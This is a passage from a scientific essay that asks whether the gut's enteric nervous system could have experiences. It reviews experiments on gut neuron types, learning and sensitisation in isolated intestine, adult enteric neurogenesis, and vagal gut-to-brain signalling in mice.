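Gomez-Frittelli, Devienne and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic cell adhesion molecule Cdh6 identifies a class of sensory neurons*, did this with intrinsic sensory neurons in which the gene *Cdh6* is active. These make up only about 7 per cent of the myenteric neurons in the lower colon, but their fibres reach every ganglion there. The team shone light on the lower end of isolated colons from five mice 17 times, and each time a motor complex began early, while the light was still on. In colons without the light-sensitive channel, 28 flashes produced none. The light-triggered complexes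 travelled backwards, from the lower end to the upper, and light on the upper or middle colon did nothing. So these neurons can start a motor complex, but the experiment does not show that they start the natural ones.

A second experiment came closer to that. The *Cdh6* neurons have an electrical current, called I<sub>H</sub>, that helps some cells fire rhythmically. A drug that blocks this current stopped the natural complexes in all six colons, and washing the drug out brought them back. Another blocker, caesium, gave a less clear result, usually making contractions weaker and more frequent. Both drugs also act on cells other than the *Cdh6* neurons. Gomez-Frittelli and colleagues point out that neurons in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, use the same current to fire in bursts once or twice a second. The thalamus features in several accounts of consciousness, but the shared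 current gives little reason to think the gut has experiences, since the heart's pacemaker uses it too.

The interneurons that Hamnett and colleagues identified by their use of glutamate behave differently. Shining light on a patch of isolated colon about 5 millimetres long made the colon push an artificial pellet along, whether the patch was in the upper, middle or lower colon and wherever the pellet was. The effect depended strongly on what the network had just done. If the pellet was already moving, the light usually led to its expulsion, but if the colon had just finished moving it, the light did very little.

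Single fibres of these neurons run as far as 40 millimetres down the mouse intestine, though they tend to be shorter in the colon than in the small intestine. Before this finding, Spencer and colleagues thought interneurons in the colon extended at most 13 millimetres, and concluded that chains of them must carry the rhythm. Some of the long-range coordination may pass through fewer neurons than they assumed.

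A result in an isolated colon may not hold in a living mouse. Hamnett and colleagues also bred mice whose enkephalin-producing neurons, which include many of the glutamate interneurons, could not release glutamate normally. Food passed through the whole gut in 163 minutes instead of the usual 295 in males, and in 124 instead of 230 in females. But their isolated colons moved a pellet at the normal speed, and transit through the small intestine was also normal. The researchers could not find where the difference arose. Neurons in the brain and spinal cord also make enkephalin, so the cause may lie outside the gut.

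Daniel Verbaro and colleagues reported the opposite mismatch in a 2026 preprint, according to ScienceAlert. They used light to activate enteric neurons marked by the gene *Pdyn*. In isolated colons, pellets moved forward. In living mice, the amount of stool did not change, but the animals froze and tightened the skin around their eyes, as mice often do when in pain. Verbaro's explanation is that nerves from outside the gut also control the bowel in a living animal and may mask the enteric neurons' effect. Pain may also have slowed the colon, because stress activates sympathetic nerves that inhibit it.

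Independent evidence shows that the outside nerves can matter this much. *Extrinsic Primary Afferent Neurons Link Visceral Pain to Colon Motility* found that electrically stimulating the mouse colon's outside sensory neurons made the colon contract only if the spinal cord was intact, so the signal had to leave the gut and come back. But the outside nerves do not always hide the effect. *Functional circuits and signal processing in the enteric nervous system* describes an experiment in which researchers used a wireless light source to activate enteric neurons containing the protein calretinin in awake, freely moving mice. This sped up the passage of material through the colon, as it had in the dish.

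An isolated colon shows what the enteric nervous system can do, but overstates how much that system controls in a living animal. The capability matters more for the partial-subject thesis. The mice's apparent pain is relevant to the other thesis because it suggests that activity in a small class of enteric neurons can reach the brain and change what the whole animal feels.

### A wave without a controller

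A mathematical model of the oesophagus shows how local interactions alone could carry a wave of contraction down the gut. In *Neurological disorders leading to mechanical dysfunction of the esophagus*, Elisha, Halder and colleagues (2024) modelled the oesophagus as a chain of segments, each with one group of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. When something stretches a segment, the excitatory group becomes active. It makes the muscle contract and also excites the inhibitory group, whose activity builds up until it silences both. If the segment is still stretched after a pause, the cycle starts again. Each segment is thus an oscillator, a system that repeats a cycle by itself.

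The segments are linked in one direction only, so that each influences the next one down. Every cycle, a segment receives a nudge from the neighbour above, and the nudge shifts its timing slightly. After a few cycles the shifts settle, and each segment starts a fixed time after its neighbour. If *T* is the length of a cycle, *d* the delay between neighbours and *s* the distance between them, then:

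start of contraction number *k* in segment *n* = *kT* + *nd*

speed of the wave = *s* / *d*

The stretched human oesophagus contracts about six times a minute, so *T* is 10 seconds. Suppose the segments are 1 centimetre apart and the delay is 0.4 seconds. The wave then moves at 2.5 centimetres a second and covers 20 centimetres in 8 seconds, so it finishes before the next one starts at the top. No segment has information about the length of the oesophagus or the position of the wave.

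Elisha and colleagues then switched off parts of the model to see what each contributed. Without the links between segments, the segments kept their rhythm but all contracted at once, so no wave travelled. Without the stretch sensors, the oesophagus stayed still on its own, and a brief stimulus at the top produced only one wave. When they removed only the signals from the stretch sensors to the inhibitory neurons, the waves ran backwards, as they do in some patients.

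The best evidence for the model is that a single group of settings reproduced several results from earlier human studies. For example, when doctors inflate a short balloon in the oesophagus and keep it inflated, the contractions stay within the stretched part. When they suddenly deflate it, one wave runs down towards the stomach. The model reproduces both responses, but a different circuit might too, so this does not prove that the oesophagus is wired this way. The model also leaves out ordinary swallowing, which the brainstem drives.

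The colon is harder to explain without a controller, because its neurons fire nearly in step over long distances while only the contraction travels. But oscillators with only local links can also synchronise. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fell into step, though each was affected only by tiny movements of the beam. A chain of oscillators can produce a travelling wave, near-synchrony or disorder, depending on the strength and direction of the links. The activity in the Flinders recordings therefore does not require a controller either.

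The fact that the gut follows local rules does not show that it is too simple to feel anything. Every neuron in the brain also responds only to the signals that reach it, and the brain has no controller above them. The model removes one argument for a second subject, that such orderly movement must have someone in charge, but it does not settle what kind of organisation a subject would need.

### Reflex, computation and "global computation"

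The gut does more than a pure reflex, such as the knee jerk, which gives the same response to the same stimulus. The gut's response depends on how fast the wall stretches, as Trendelenburg found, and on what the network has just done, as Hamnett and colleagues found. It also depends on the balance of excitation and inhibition at each point, and the gut can switch between mixing food and moving it along. The gut computes if computation means combining several inputs with an internal state to produce an output. A washing machine also meets that definition, so meeting it is very little evidence that the gut could support experience.

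The gut's computations also seem to be largely built in. *Regional complexity in enteric neuron wiring reflects diversity of motility patterns* stimulated small spots in the mouse colon and mapped which neurons responded. The upper colon, which moves in several patterns, had circuit components missing from the lower colon, which moves mainly by peristalsis. The study concludes that the control of movement is "hard-wired", with more complex wiring in regions that produce more patterns, though experience may still adjust the strength of the connections. The spinal cord controls walking in a similar way. A cat with a severed spinal cord can learn to step on a treadmill with its hind legs, and its cord adjusts the stepping to the speed of the belt.

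Scientists once argued about whether that kind of flexibility is a sign of feeling. In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger reported that a decapitated frog would wipe acid off its skin with the nearest leg, and would try the other leg if he had removed the first. He concluded that the frog's spinal cord was conscious. The philosopher Hermann Lotze replied that the cord was only repeating routines it had acquired while the frog still had a brain. Most physiologists eventually rejected Pflüger's view, although no experiment had ruled it out. The isolated-gut experiments have shown nothing as flexible as the frog's change of leg. So if the gut's behaviour in a dish is evidence of feeling, the frog's behaviour is at least as strong evidence that its spinal cord could feel.

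If Hasler's "global computation" only means that activity covers a large part of the organ, the Flinders work supports him, at least in mice. Spencer and colleagues found coordination across 50 millimetres of a colon less than 70 millimetres long, and it depended on neurons. The human colon is about a metre and a half long, and the mouse recordings can't show that human neurons coordinate their firing along its full length.

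But Hasler needs a stronger meaning, in which the gut combines information from many places into one result that then guides the whole organ. Synchrony is weak evidence for that. When thousands of neurons fire together twice a second, each carries much the same information as the others, so the network may be transmitting little more than the fact that a motor complex is under way and perhaps its direction. In a generalised epileptic seizure, huge numbers of brain cells fire in step and the person is unconscious.

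The best evidence for the stronger meaning of "global" is probably Hamnett and colleagues' finding that light on one part of the colon can move a pellet in another, and that the effect depends on what the colon was doing beforehand. This shows that distant parts influence each other, but a simple start signal passed along the colon would explain most of it. A better test would apply two different stimuli at once, such as stretch at one end of an isolated colon and a nutrient at the other, and record from neurons in the middle. If those neurons responded to the combination in a way that neither stimulus nor their sum could predict, the colon would be integrating information over a distance. If they responded only to whichever signal arrived first, "global" would describe little more than how far the activity spreads.

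## Whether the gut learns and remembers

The gut's wiring may be largely built in, but a fixed circuit can still respond differently after use. Hasler calls the enteric nervous system a learning system and lists "conditioned learning" among its markers of sentience, the signs that researchers treat as evidence that a system can feel. He grants that a system can learn without having experiences. Whether learning in the gut is evidence of feeling therefore depends largely on what kind of learning its neurons can do, and whether they can do it without the brain.

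### Four kinds of learning

Habituation is the simplest kind of learning. *Habituation mechanisms and their importance for cognitive function* (Schmid, Wilson and Rankin, 2015) defines it as a progressive decline in the response to a repeated stimulus that isn't caused by tired muscles or adapting sensory receptors. For example, a snail pulls in its head when someone taps its shell, but stops doing so after enough taps. If a different stimulus, such as a puff of air, immediately brings the response back (dishabituation), the muscles can't have been exhausted.

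Sensitisation is the opposite. After a strong or repeated stimulus, the animal responds more than before, often to other stimuli as well.

In classical conditioning, a neutral stimulus that regularly comes before an important one starts to produce a response by itself. For example, a dog learns to salivate at a sound that comes before its dinner. The dog has stored a relation between two events, whereas habituation and sensitisation require only a record of how often or how strongly one event has happened.

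An animal capable of open-ended associative learning can also learn that a new combination of features matters when none of them matters alone, link a cue to an outcome that comes after a gap, and build new associations on old ones. This kind of learning matters most to claims about experience. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, whom Hasler cites, treat a version of it as the sign that consciousness has evolved.

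The simpler kinds of learning are weak evidence of experience because they occur where few people suspect any. Slime moulds, which have no neurons, habituate. *Transcriptional regulation of long-term memory in the marine snail Aplysia* classes both sensitisation and classical conditioning as implicit memory, which works without conscious recall. Even a spinal cord cut off from the brain can learn. In one experiment, rats with severed cords learned to hold up a hind leg that was shocked whenever it dropped, while rats that received the same shocks regardless of the leg's position did not. Open-ended learning, by contrast, is known only in animals with brains.

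### Habituation in the gut

Michael Schemann, Thomas Frieling and Paul Enck make the fullest case for learning in the gut in their review *To learn, to remember, to forget*. In his Gut Microbiota for Health summary of the review, *Is there evidence that supports learning and memory in the gut*, Enck writes that the mechanisms of habituation, dishabituation and sensitisation in the sea slug *Aplysia*, such as a neuron releasing less transmitter, also apply to the ENS.

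Schemann is more cautious in *The enteric nervous system* (Annahazi and Schemann, 2020), which says that the gut has all the electrical and molecular "proxies" for habituation, facilitation and conditioned learning, but that rigorous proof or disproof is still needed. A proxy is a change in cells that accompanies learning in other animals. Finding one in the gut shows that its neurons have suitable parts for learning, but not that any gut reflex habituates. Many pressure-sensitive enteric neurons also stop firing soon after a steady pressure begins. This is receptor adaptation, which could be mistaken for habituation, but Schmid and colleagues' definition excludes it.

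A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could repeatedly stretch a piece of isolated intestine until its contractions weakened, then stroke the lining elsewhere. If the next stretch produced a full contraction again, the intestine would have passed the same test as the snail.

### Sensitisation in the gut

The evidence for sensitisation is much better. Furness, Clerc and Kunze, in *Memory in the enteric nervous system*, bring together results from people, rats and isolated intestine, including their own recordings from single neurons. Two more results come from *Neuroinflammation in inflammatory bowel disease* and *Cholera Toxin Induces Sustained Hyperexcitability in Myenteric, but Not Submucosal, AH Neurons*, and the last one in the table comes from Enck's summary.

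| Preparation | Stimulus | Change and how long it lasted | CNS connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | Stretch of one part of the small intestine | More discomfort when a neighbouring part was then stretched | Yes |
| Living rats | Stretch of the gut | Larger rise or fall in blood pressure, an indirect sign of pain, at the next stretch | Yes |
| Isolated intestine, its reflex first weakened by drugs | Five-second stretches every two minutes | Stronger reflex, developing over 10 to 20 minutes | No |
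| Sensory neurons in guinea pig small intestine | One electrical pulse a second to their input fibres for 1 to 30 minutes | More excitable for up to 3.5 hours | No |
| Sensory neurons in inflamed intestine | Brief stimulation | More excitable for 27 minutes to 3 hours | Only while the inflammation developed |
| Isolated guinea pig small intestine | Cholera toxin inside the gut | Sensory neurons responded to weaker stimulation, and for longer, when recorded afterwards | No |
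| Gut from animals that had had colitis or severe stress | The earlier illness or stress | Long-term changes in movement that remained after isolation | During the illness or stress, but not the test |

The experiments on volunteers and living rats can't show where the change took place, because the spinal cord and brain also become more sensitive after repeated painful input. The isolated preparations exclude the spinal cord and brain, so some sensitisation happens in the gut wall.

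The colitis result is the longest-lasting change, but the gut was still connected to the brain when it began, and in the case of stress the brain must have been involved. The result therefore shows that something in the gut wall kept the change, but not that the gut would have acquired it alone. It also doesn't show that neurons store the change in movement, since inflammation affects muscle, glia and immune cells too. A lasting effect of an injury, such as a stiff knee, is not necessarily a memory.

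### How a sensory neuron stays excitable for hours

Furness and colleagues can explain much of their 3.5-hour effect. It involves the intrinsic sensory neurons, which normally have a strong brake on their firing. When one of them fires, calcium enters the cell and opens a set of potassium channels. Potassium ions then flow out, making the inside of the cell more negative. *Beyond the Microbiota* reports that this brake lasts 2 to 30 seconds, compared with at most a tenth of a second in the other main electrical type of enteric neuron. Before the experiment, half a second of injected current made a sensory neuron fire at most three times.

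These neurons also excite one another, mainly by releasing a transmitter called substance P. Its receptor sets off a chain of chemical signals inside the receiving cell, which close the potassium channels that restrain its firing. After a burst of input lasting a second or less, the channels stay closed for one to several minutes. Furness and colleagues tested longer input because the sensory neurons probably stay active for long periods while the gut digests a meal. They stimulated the input fibres once a second for one to four minutes at a time. The neurons gradually became more excitable, and each round of stimulation added to the effect.

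Closing the channels also raises the cell's electrical resistance, which matters because of Ohm's law:

change in voltage = current × resistance

If the cell's resistance rises by half, an input that used to shift its voltage by 10 millivolts will shift it by 15, which may be enough to make the cell fire. In the experiment, neurons that had fired only at the start of the injected current began firing throughout it.

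It is less certain why the channels stay closed for hours. Furness and colleagues suggest that enzymes attach phosphate groups to the channels, or to a protein that controls them, and that the channels work normally again only when other enzymes remove the phosphate. Activating two of the enzymes that attach phosphate does close the channels in these neurons. In the cholera toxin experiment, too, the sensory neurons themselves had changed, rather than the signals they received.

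Furness and colleagues compare their effect to long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections that many neuroscientists think underlies memory in the brain. The chemistry may well be similar, but long-term potentiation mostly strengthens the connections that were active, while a more excitable neuron responds more strongly to all its inputs. A gut neuron changed in this way retains a trace of its earlier activity, but not of the order in which stimuli arrived. The effect is also not especially long-lasting compared with sensitisation in sea slugs, which lasts from minutes to a few hours after one strong stimulus and from days to several weeks after repeated ones.

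The effect may matter more to the contributory thesis. Furness and colleagues suggest that it plays a part in irritable bowel syndrome, in which ordinary digestion can hurt and gut reflexes can be exaggerated. If sensitised enteric neurons drive stronger contractions, and those contractions excite the nerves running to the spinal cord, then a change stored in the gut wall would alter the person's sensations for hours. Experiments on isolated gut provide some support for the first step, but the whole chain is still a hypothesis.

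### Conditioning in the gut

Classical conditioning requires two stimuli and evidence that pairing them changed the response, whereas a stronger response to one repeated stimulus is sensitisation. Gut researchers sometimes use "conditioning" more loosely. Furness and colleagues call a stretch "conditioning" simply because it comes before the test. Enck suggests that the gut's growing response to repeated stimulation may be short-term conditioning, though he allows that more sensitive sensors could explain it.

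To test whether the gut can learn an association, researchers could repeatedly put a harmless chemical on the lining of an isolated piece of gut just before stretching it. A second piece would get the same number of doses and stretches, but timed independently of each other. If the chemical alone later made the first piece contract but not the second, the gut would have learned the association. Without the second piece, researchers could mistake a general rise in excitability for learning. Enck's summary describes no such experiment.

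People learn associations that involve the gut. In an interview with Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2024), researchers describe conditioning patients and healthy volunteers with unpleasant stimuli to find out how people learn and unlearn gut pain. Someone who can't face prawns after one made them ill has also learned an association. In both cases the gut is connected to the brain, and the association probably forms in the brain, with the gut signalling that something has gone wrong.

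It would not be very surprising if the isolated gut could be conditioned. *Habituation, sensitization, and Pavlovian conditioning* argues that associative learning depends on sensitisation, which the gut has. In *Aplysia*, a shock strengthens a sensory neuron's connections more if that neuron was active just beforehand, and this small addition to sensitisation is enough to link two events. Enteric neurons might do something similar, but so far nobody has shown conditioning in the gut by itself. Hasler credits the gut with conditioning in his table, but later in the same paper he lists it among the things to look for in a disconnected gut.

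The case for open-ended learning in the gut is even weaker. Enck says there is no evidence of explicit learning there, and simple conditioning, which more elaborate associations would build on, has not been clearly shown either. So far, there is better evidence of learning in the rat's severed spinal cord than in the gut.

### How microbes, parasites and allergy change the neurons

Enteric neurons also change over days and weeks in response to what is in the gut. In 2025 Tan, Jaiswal and colleagues published an atlas of these changes in *Science*. They used single-cell sequencing on enteric neurons from mice that had no gut microbes, a controlled set of microbes, allergies or parasitic worms.

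Mass General Brigham's *Mapping How Gut Neurons Respond to Bacteria, Parasites and Food Allergy* reports that some sensory neurons varied greatly in number between regions and conditions. For example, those that make gastrin-releasing peptide became more common in the colons of germ-free mice. The Food Allergy Science Initiative, which helped fund the work, says this did not happen in the ileum, the last part of the small intestine. The motor neurons kept stable numbers but gradually shifted their gene activity.

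Another group of sensory neurons, which make neuromedin U, has receptors for immune signals that the body releases during allergy and worm infection. These signals activated the neurons directly, and blocking two of the signals stopped the neurons' genetic response during a severe allergic reaction. *Bi-directional communication between intrinsic enteric neurons and ILC2s inhibits host defense* (2025) also found that worm infection activated some enteric neurons and changed their gene activity.

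This is adaptation, and most of it doesn't look like learning. Skin thickens where a spade rubs it, but that useful response to past rubbing isn't learning. Similarly, the neurons seem to adjust to a condition while it lasts. *Intestinal microbiota shapes gut physiology and regulates enteric neurons and glia* found that wiping out gut bacteria with antibiotics reduced the number of enteric neurons, and that their density recovered when the bacteria came back. Those counts give no evidence that the neurons stored a lasting record of the antibiotics.

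The immune system in the gut wall has an excellent memory for particular foods and microbes. Its cells and antibodies can recognise one peanut protein years after the first exposure. An enteric neuron can respond to the resulting immune signals without storing anything about peanuts. Similarly, Hasler describes the temporary intolerance that can follow a long break from a food as "a form of forgetting", but he attributes the effects of long-term diet to enzymes, the gut lining and microbes, all of which can change without any neuron learning.

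### Secretion before a meal

Digestion begins before food arrives, at the sight, smell or expectation of a meal, and this response is partly learned. Hasler also cites it as evidence that the gut anticipates the future. But JoVE's *Digestion and enteric nervous system* explains that the brain responds to the cues and then signals the digestive organs, partly through the vagus nerve, to release saliva, acid and enzymes.

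Ivan Pavlov demonstrated the vagus's role in dogs around 1890. He rearranged the oesophagus so that whatever a dog swallowed fell out before it reached the stomach. The stomach still secreted juice when the dog ate, but not after he had cut the vagus nerves. So the dog's brain made the prediction and triggered the secretion through the vagus. Hasler's other example, the gastric phase, begins when food stretches the stomach, so it doesn't anticipate a meal. Earlier in the paper he is more careful, and says that anticipation in the gut is "more assumed than demonstrated".

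The peristaltic reflex relaxes the gut wall ahead of a pellet, so in one limited sense the gut prepares for what is coming. Fixed connections are enough to produce this reflex, without any learning.

It would be better evidence of learning if researchers gave an isolated gut a nutrient every ten minutes, left out one dose and found that the gut still reacted on time. Even that would be weak evidence of experience, because slime moulds, which have no neurons, can do something similar. In 2008 researchers in Japan chilled slime moulds three times at regular intervals, and the moulds often slowed down when the fourth chill was due, although none came.

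### Do the neurons keep a lifelong record?

Hasler's other argument that the gut learns is that most enteric neurons never divide once they have formed. He says that each one therefore "accumulates experience across the lifespan" and that every human gut is a unique record of what its owner has eaten and survived. He acknowledges that scientists disagree about whether adults grow new enteric neurons, but this disagreement is a more serious problem for his argument than he suggests.

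Kulkarni, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Age-associated changes in lineage composition of the enteric nervous system*, bred mice in which all descendants of the neural crest should glow red. The neural crest is the embryonic tissue that supplies the gut's first neurons. In two-month-old mice, about 44 per cent of 2,216 myenteric neurons did not glow. In a second strain, the glow marked descendants of the mesoderm, the embryonic layer that forms muscle and blood vessels, and about half of 484 neurons glowed. These mesoderm-derived neurons arrived after birth and came to outnumber the original ones as the mice aged.

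Kulkarni and colleagues got similar results with other labels, and two other laboratories had already seen unlabelled neurons, which makes it less likely that the missing glow was just a failure of the label. The identity of the newer cells is less certain, because they also carry a protein typical of muscle. The journal's editors found convincing evidence of an unusual cell type with neuronal markers and thought the mesoderm hypothesis deserved further study, but they did not consider the cells' identity settled.

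Kulkarni's team had earlier made a still bolder claim, that the gut steadily makes new neurons to replace dying ones. *The Aging Enteric Nervous System* describes how they gave adult mice BrdU, a chemical that cells build into their DNA when they copy it, to mark neurons born after the dose. Others have looked for such neurons and found hardly any. *Harnessing the Power of Enteric Glial Cells' Plasticity and Multipotency* reports a 2011 study by Joseph and colleagues that used BrdU in 85 rodents, some with gut injuries. Glial cells divided readily, but only one rat had new neurons, which made up about 6 per cent of the neurons in a damaged stretch of its gut.

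According to *How to Heal the Gut's Brain*, the predominant view is that adult mammals produce few or no new enteric neurons, except after inflammation or certain drugs. *Recent advances in understanding the roles of the enteric nervous system* calls the reported massive turnover "rather incredible" and recommends robust further study, while *The interaction between intestinal microenvironment and stroke* repeats it as established fact. More recently, *Detection of Mitotic Neuroblasts Provides Additional Evidence of Steady-State Neurogenesis* reported dividing neuron precursors in the adult mouse intestine, at similar rates in two regions and in both sexes.

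Careful searches for rapid, constant turnover have produced such conflicting results that it looks doubtful. The slower replacement with age has better support, at least in mice, and is enough to challenge Hasler's view. If most of an old mouse's enteric neurons formed after birth, many of them were not there for its early meals and infections. Nobody has shown how much of this replacement happens in healthy people.

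A record can outlive the cells that hold it. A tattoo lasts for decades partly because, when a pigment-filled skin cell dies, its neighbours take up the ink. New enteric neurons might likewise take over the connections or chemical state of the old ones, but there is no evidence yet that they do. If the sceptics are right and the original neurons last for life, their long life alone wouldn't make them a record. Most heart muscle cells also last for decades without storing a record of the heart's past. Hasler would need to show that a particular diet or illness leaves a specific trace in enteric neurons that lasts for years.

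## Animal experiments on signals from gut to brain

Any traces that past meals and illnesses leave in enteric neurons can affect what an animal feels only if signals leave the gut. Researchers can switch particular types of cell on or off in mice and rats and watch what the animals do next, so animal experiments provide the best causal evidence for the contributory thesis. They provide less evidence about the enteric nervous system, because many of the signals travel from the gut lining to the brain without passing through an enteric neuron.

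### The routes to the brain

| Route | What carries the signal | Typical speed | Likely content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagal | Sensory neurons with cell bodies in the neck | Seconds or less | Nutrients, stretch, nearby hormones |
| Spinal | Sensory neurons with cell bodies beside the spinal cord | Seconds or less | Painful stretch, inflammation, a full bowel |
| Hormonal | Hormones in the blood | Minutes | The arrival of a meal, fullness |
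| Immune | Cytokines, the signalling proteins of immune cells | Hours | Infection, inflammation |
| Microbial | Pieces of bacteria and the chemicals they make | Seconds to days | Which microbes are present and what they are digesting |

The vagal neurons have their cell bodies in two clusters called the nodose ganglia. Their endings don't reach the food, so they rely on enteroendocrine cells, the sensor cells of the gut lining, to detect chemicals. The spinal neurons matter more for pain. In *Splanchnic and Pelvic Spinal Afferent Pathways Relay Sensory Information*, a 2025 mouse study, researchers painfully stretched the colon and counted the neurons that became active. After they removed the sensory ganglia at one level of the spine, fewer neurons responded in the matching part of the spinal cord.

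Hormones are slower, and cholecystokinin (CCK), which enteroendocrine cells release in response to food, takes minutes to peak in the blood after an animal eats. Gut hormones also break down quickly in the blood, according to *Gut microbes and metabolites as modulators of blood-brain barrier integrity*, so many of their effects probably depend on nerve endings close to where the cells release them. *First Encounters* describes an immune route, in which bacterial molecules trigger the release of cytokines. In adult animals, this release activates part of the hypothalamus, a region that controls hunger and stress hormones.

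Microbes mostly use the other four routes. For example, *The Microbiota–Gut–Brain Axis in Obesity* explains that some bacteria produce short-chain fatty acids that make enteroendocrine cells release GLP-1 and PYY, two hormones that excite vagal endings and reduce appetite.

### From the gut lining to the vagus

Kaelberer, Buchanan and colleagues (2018), in *A gut-brain neural circuit for nutrient sensory transduction*, concluded that some enteroendocrine cells form synapses with the vagus nerve. Until then, most researchers thought that these cells reached the brain only by releasing hormones. Working in Diego Bohórquez's laboratory at Duke University, the team used a virus that spreads between connected cells to trace a path from enteroendocrine cells to vagal neurons. They also grew the two kinds of cell together in a dish, where vagal neurons connected to an enteroendocrine cell responded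 with delays measured in milliseconds. Blocking the receptors for the transmitter glutamate stopped the response, and washing the blocker away restored it. The team named the cells that form these synapses neuropod cells.

Researchers next asked whether neuropod cells affect behaviour. Mice strongly prefer sugar water to water containing a calorie-free sweetener. Taste can't fully explain this preference, because animals without sweet taste receptors can still develop a strong preference for sugar, as Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) note in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*.

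Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, ran solutions of sugars and sweeteners through the upper small intestine of anaesthetised mice while recording from the vagus nerve in the neck. Nearly all of them raised the nerve's firing within seconds. Fructose did not, and neither did sucrose (table sugar) in the colon. In mice bred so that green light would silence their neuropod cells, the light abolished the responses to both sucrose and the sweetener sucralose.

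The vagus carries separate signals for sucrose and the artificial sweetener sucralose. Glutamate transmitted the early response to sucrose, while the response to sucralose depended on a different transmitter, ATP. Of 54 vagal neurons imaged in living mice, 41 per cent responded only to sucrose, 22 per cent only to sucralose, and none to both.

To test the mice's choices, Buchanan and colleagues had to shine light inside a moving gut without puncturing it, so they made a flexible optical fibre less than a quarter of a millimetre thick. They implanted it in the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Each mouse then had an hour to drink from two bottles, one with sucrose and one with sucralose. In a second experiment on ordinary mice, the team infused glutamate blockers into the duodenum instead of using light.

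| Condition | Mice | Sucrose as a share of what they drank |
|---|---|---|
| Green light, cells not light-sensitive | 5 | 90.8% |
| Green light, neuropod cells silenced | 8 | 58.9% |
| Infusion without blockers | 4 | 82.4% |
| Infusion of glutamate blockers | 4 | 44.0% |

If a mouse had no preference, sucrose would make up about 50 per cent of what it drank. The silenced mice drank as much in total as before and moved around normally, so they were probably not ill, and their preference returned once the light was off. Switching the cells on made mice drink more sucralose. The groups were small, but the effects were large and reversible.

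Buchanan and colleagues go beyond these data when they write that "a gratifying experience requires a gut sensation". They measured drinking, which a gut signal could influence without being felt. *Gut sensing of food ingredients and interoception‐mediated regulation of feeding* describes such signals as reaching the brain without entering awareness.

Neuropod cells also don't fully explain the preference for sugar. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, mice learned to prefer flavours that came with an infusion of glucose into the stomach. The preference was much weaker when the infusion was a glucose-like molecule that the body can't use for energy. Surgically bypassing the duodenum made no difference, although it had in earlier experiments. Glucose infused into the vein that runs from the gut to the liver raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits,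 but the unusable molecule did not. Yet that molecule excited the vagus in Buchanan and colleagues' recordings. Perhaps the fast vagal signal helps mice tell two drinks apart, while a slower signal from absorbed glucose lets them learn which flavours to seek.

### Do the cells form true synapses?

The gap between two cells at a synapse is typically 10 to 20 nanometres wide. Nick Spencer's laboratory doubts that enteroendocrine cells and vagal endings come anywhere near that close in an intact gut.

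Spencer, Kyloh and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of vagal afferent nerve endings in the mouse colon*, injected a tracer into the right nodose ganglion of 24 mice and waited 7 to 10 days for it to travel down the nerve fibres. They found labelled fibres in the colon in 10 mice and endings in its lining in six. The endings were on average about 30 micrometres from the nearest serotonin-releasing enterochromaffin cell, more than a thousand times the width of a synapse. Only seven of 1,343 enterochromaffin cells lay close against a vagal fibre, and each time the fibre was passing by rather than ending there. They conclude that serotonin reaches the vagus by diffusing through the tissue. They add that the mouse colon replaces half of these cells every two weeks, so a nerve that relied on synapses would constantly have to make new ones.

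These findings don't directly contradict the Duke group's, because Spencer and colleagues looked at serotonin cells in the colon, whereas the sugar experiments involved CCK cells in the small intestine. A 1996 study by Berthoud and Patterson, which Spencer's group cites, is more relevant. It found that most vagal fibres in the rat small intestine were tens to hundreds of micrometres from the nearest CCK cell. But a minority of fibres could still make close contact, and these might be enough to carry the signal.

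The Duke group's best reply is evidence about how the cells function, much of which was already in the 2022 paper. Neuropod cells have active genes for building synapses, and blocking glutamate weakens both the vagal response to sugar and the preference for it. This evidence shows that the cells use glutamate to signal, but it doesn't show that the gap between them and the vagus nerve is narrow.

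The speed of the response could help to settle the matter. A molecule diffusing through tissue takes roughly this long to cover a distance *x*:

time = *x*² / 6*D*

*D* measures how fast the molecule spreads, and about 300 square micrometres per second is plausible for glutamate. At that value, glutamate would take half a second to cross 30 micrometres and less than a millionth of a second to cross a synapse. Diffusion could therefore explain the responses in living mice, which began within seconds, although the glutamate would be very dilute on arrival. Diffusion across 30 micrometres is too slow to explain delays of a few milliseconds, but those were measured in cells in a dish, where neurons may form contacts that they don't form in the body.

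Researchers also disagree about which transmitter matters. Buchanan and colleagues found that a drug that blocks CCK receptors left the first two minutes of the vagal response to sucrose intact. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, imaging of individual vagal neurons showed that the same drug abolished responses in those that react to both sugar and fat. If CCK carries the whole signal, there is less need for a glutamate synapse. An October 2026 review, *Microbial metabolites as modulators of gut–brain communication in neurodegeneration*, accepts that the synapses exist in mice but says direct confirmation in the human intestine "remains limited".

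The dispute makes little difference to whether the gut could have experiences. Whether the transmitter crosses 20 nanometres or 30 micrometres, it passes from a cell in the gut lining to a neuron whose cell body is in the neck, and no enteric neuron has to take part.

### Reward and memory

Signals in the vagus can be rewarding even without food. In *A Neural Circuit for Gut-Induced Reward*, Han, Tellez and colleagues (2018) made the gut's vagal sensory neurons sensitive to light in mice. When the light stimulated neurons of the right nodose ganglion, mice worked to switch it on again. They also came to prefer flavours and places paired with the light, and neurons in the midbrain released dopamine. Stimulating the left ganglion, which connects to different pathways in the brain, had none of these effects.

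If a mouse can feel anything, its willingness to work for a stimulus is reasonable evidence that it likes the stimulus. Han and colleagues' result therefore supports the causal reading of the contributory thesis. But the light acted on vagal neurons, so nothing had to happen in the gut. The result also can't show that there is a second subject, because the whole mouse, under the control of its brain, works for the light.

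Removing vagal signals has roughly the opposite effect. *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* (Otsuki, Ichiki and Terunuma, 2026) describes a 2026 study in which Onimus and colleagues cut the vagus below the diaphragm. The animals could still learn to work for a reward but completed fewer trials, and they were less inclined to return to a place where they had received a drug.

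Gut signals can also put an animal off a food. When researchers activated different types of enteroendocrine cell in mice, several types reduced eating. Mice learned to avoid a food when some of these types were activated, and to prefer it when others were. The signals therefore differ in something like valence, the felt goodness or badness of a state, although learned avoidance doesn't prove that the mice felt bad.

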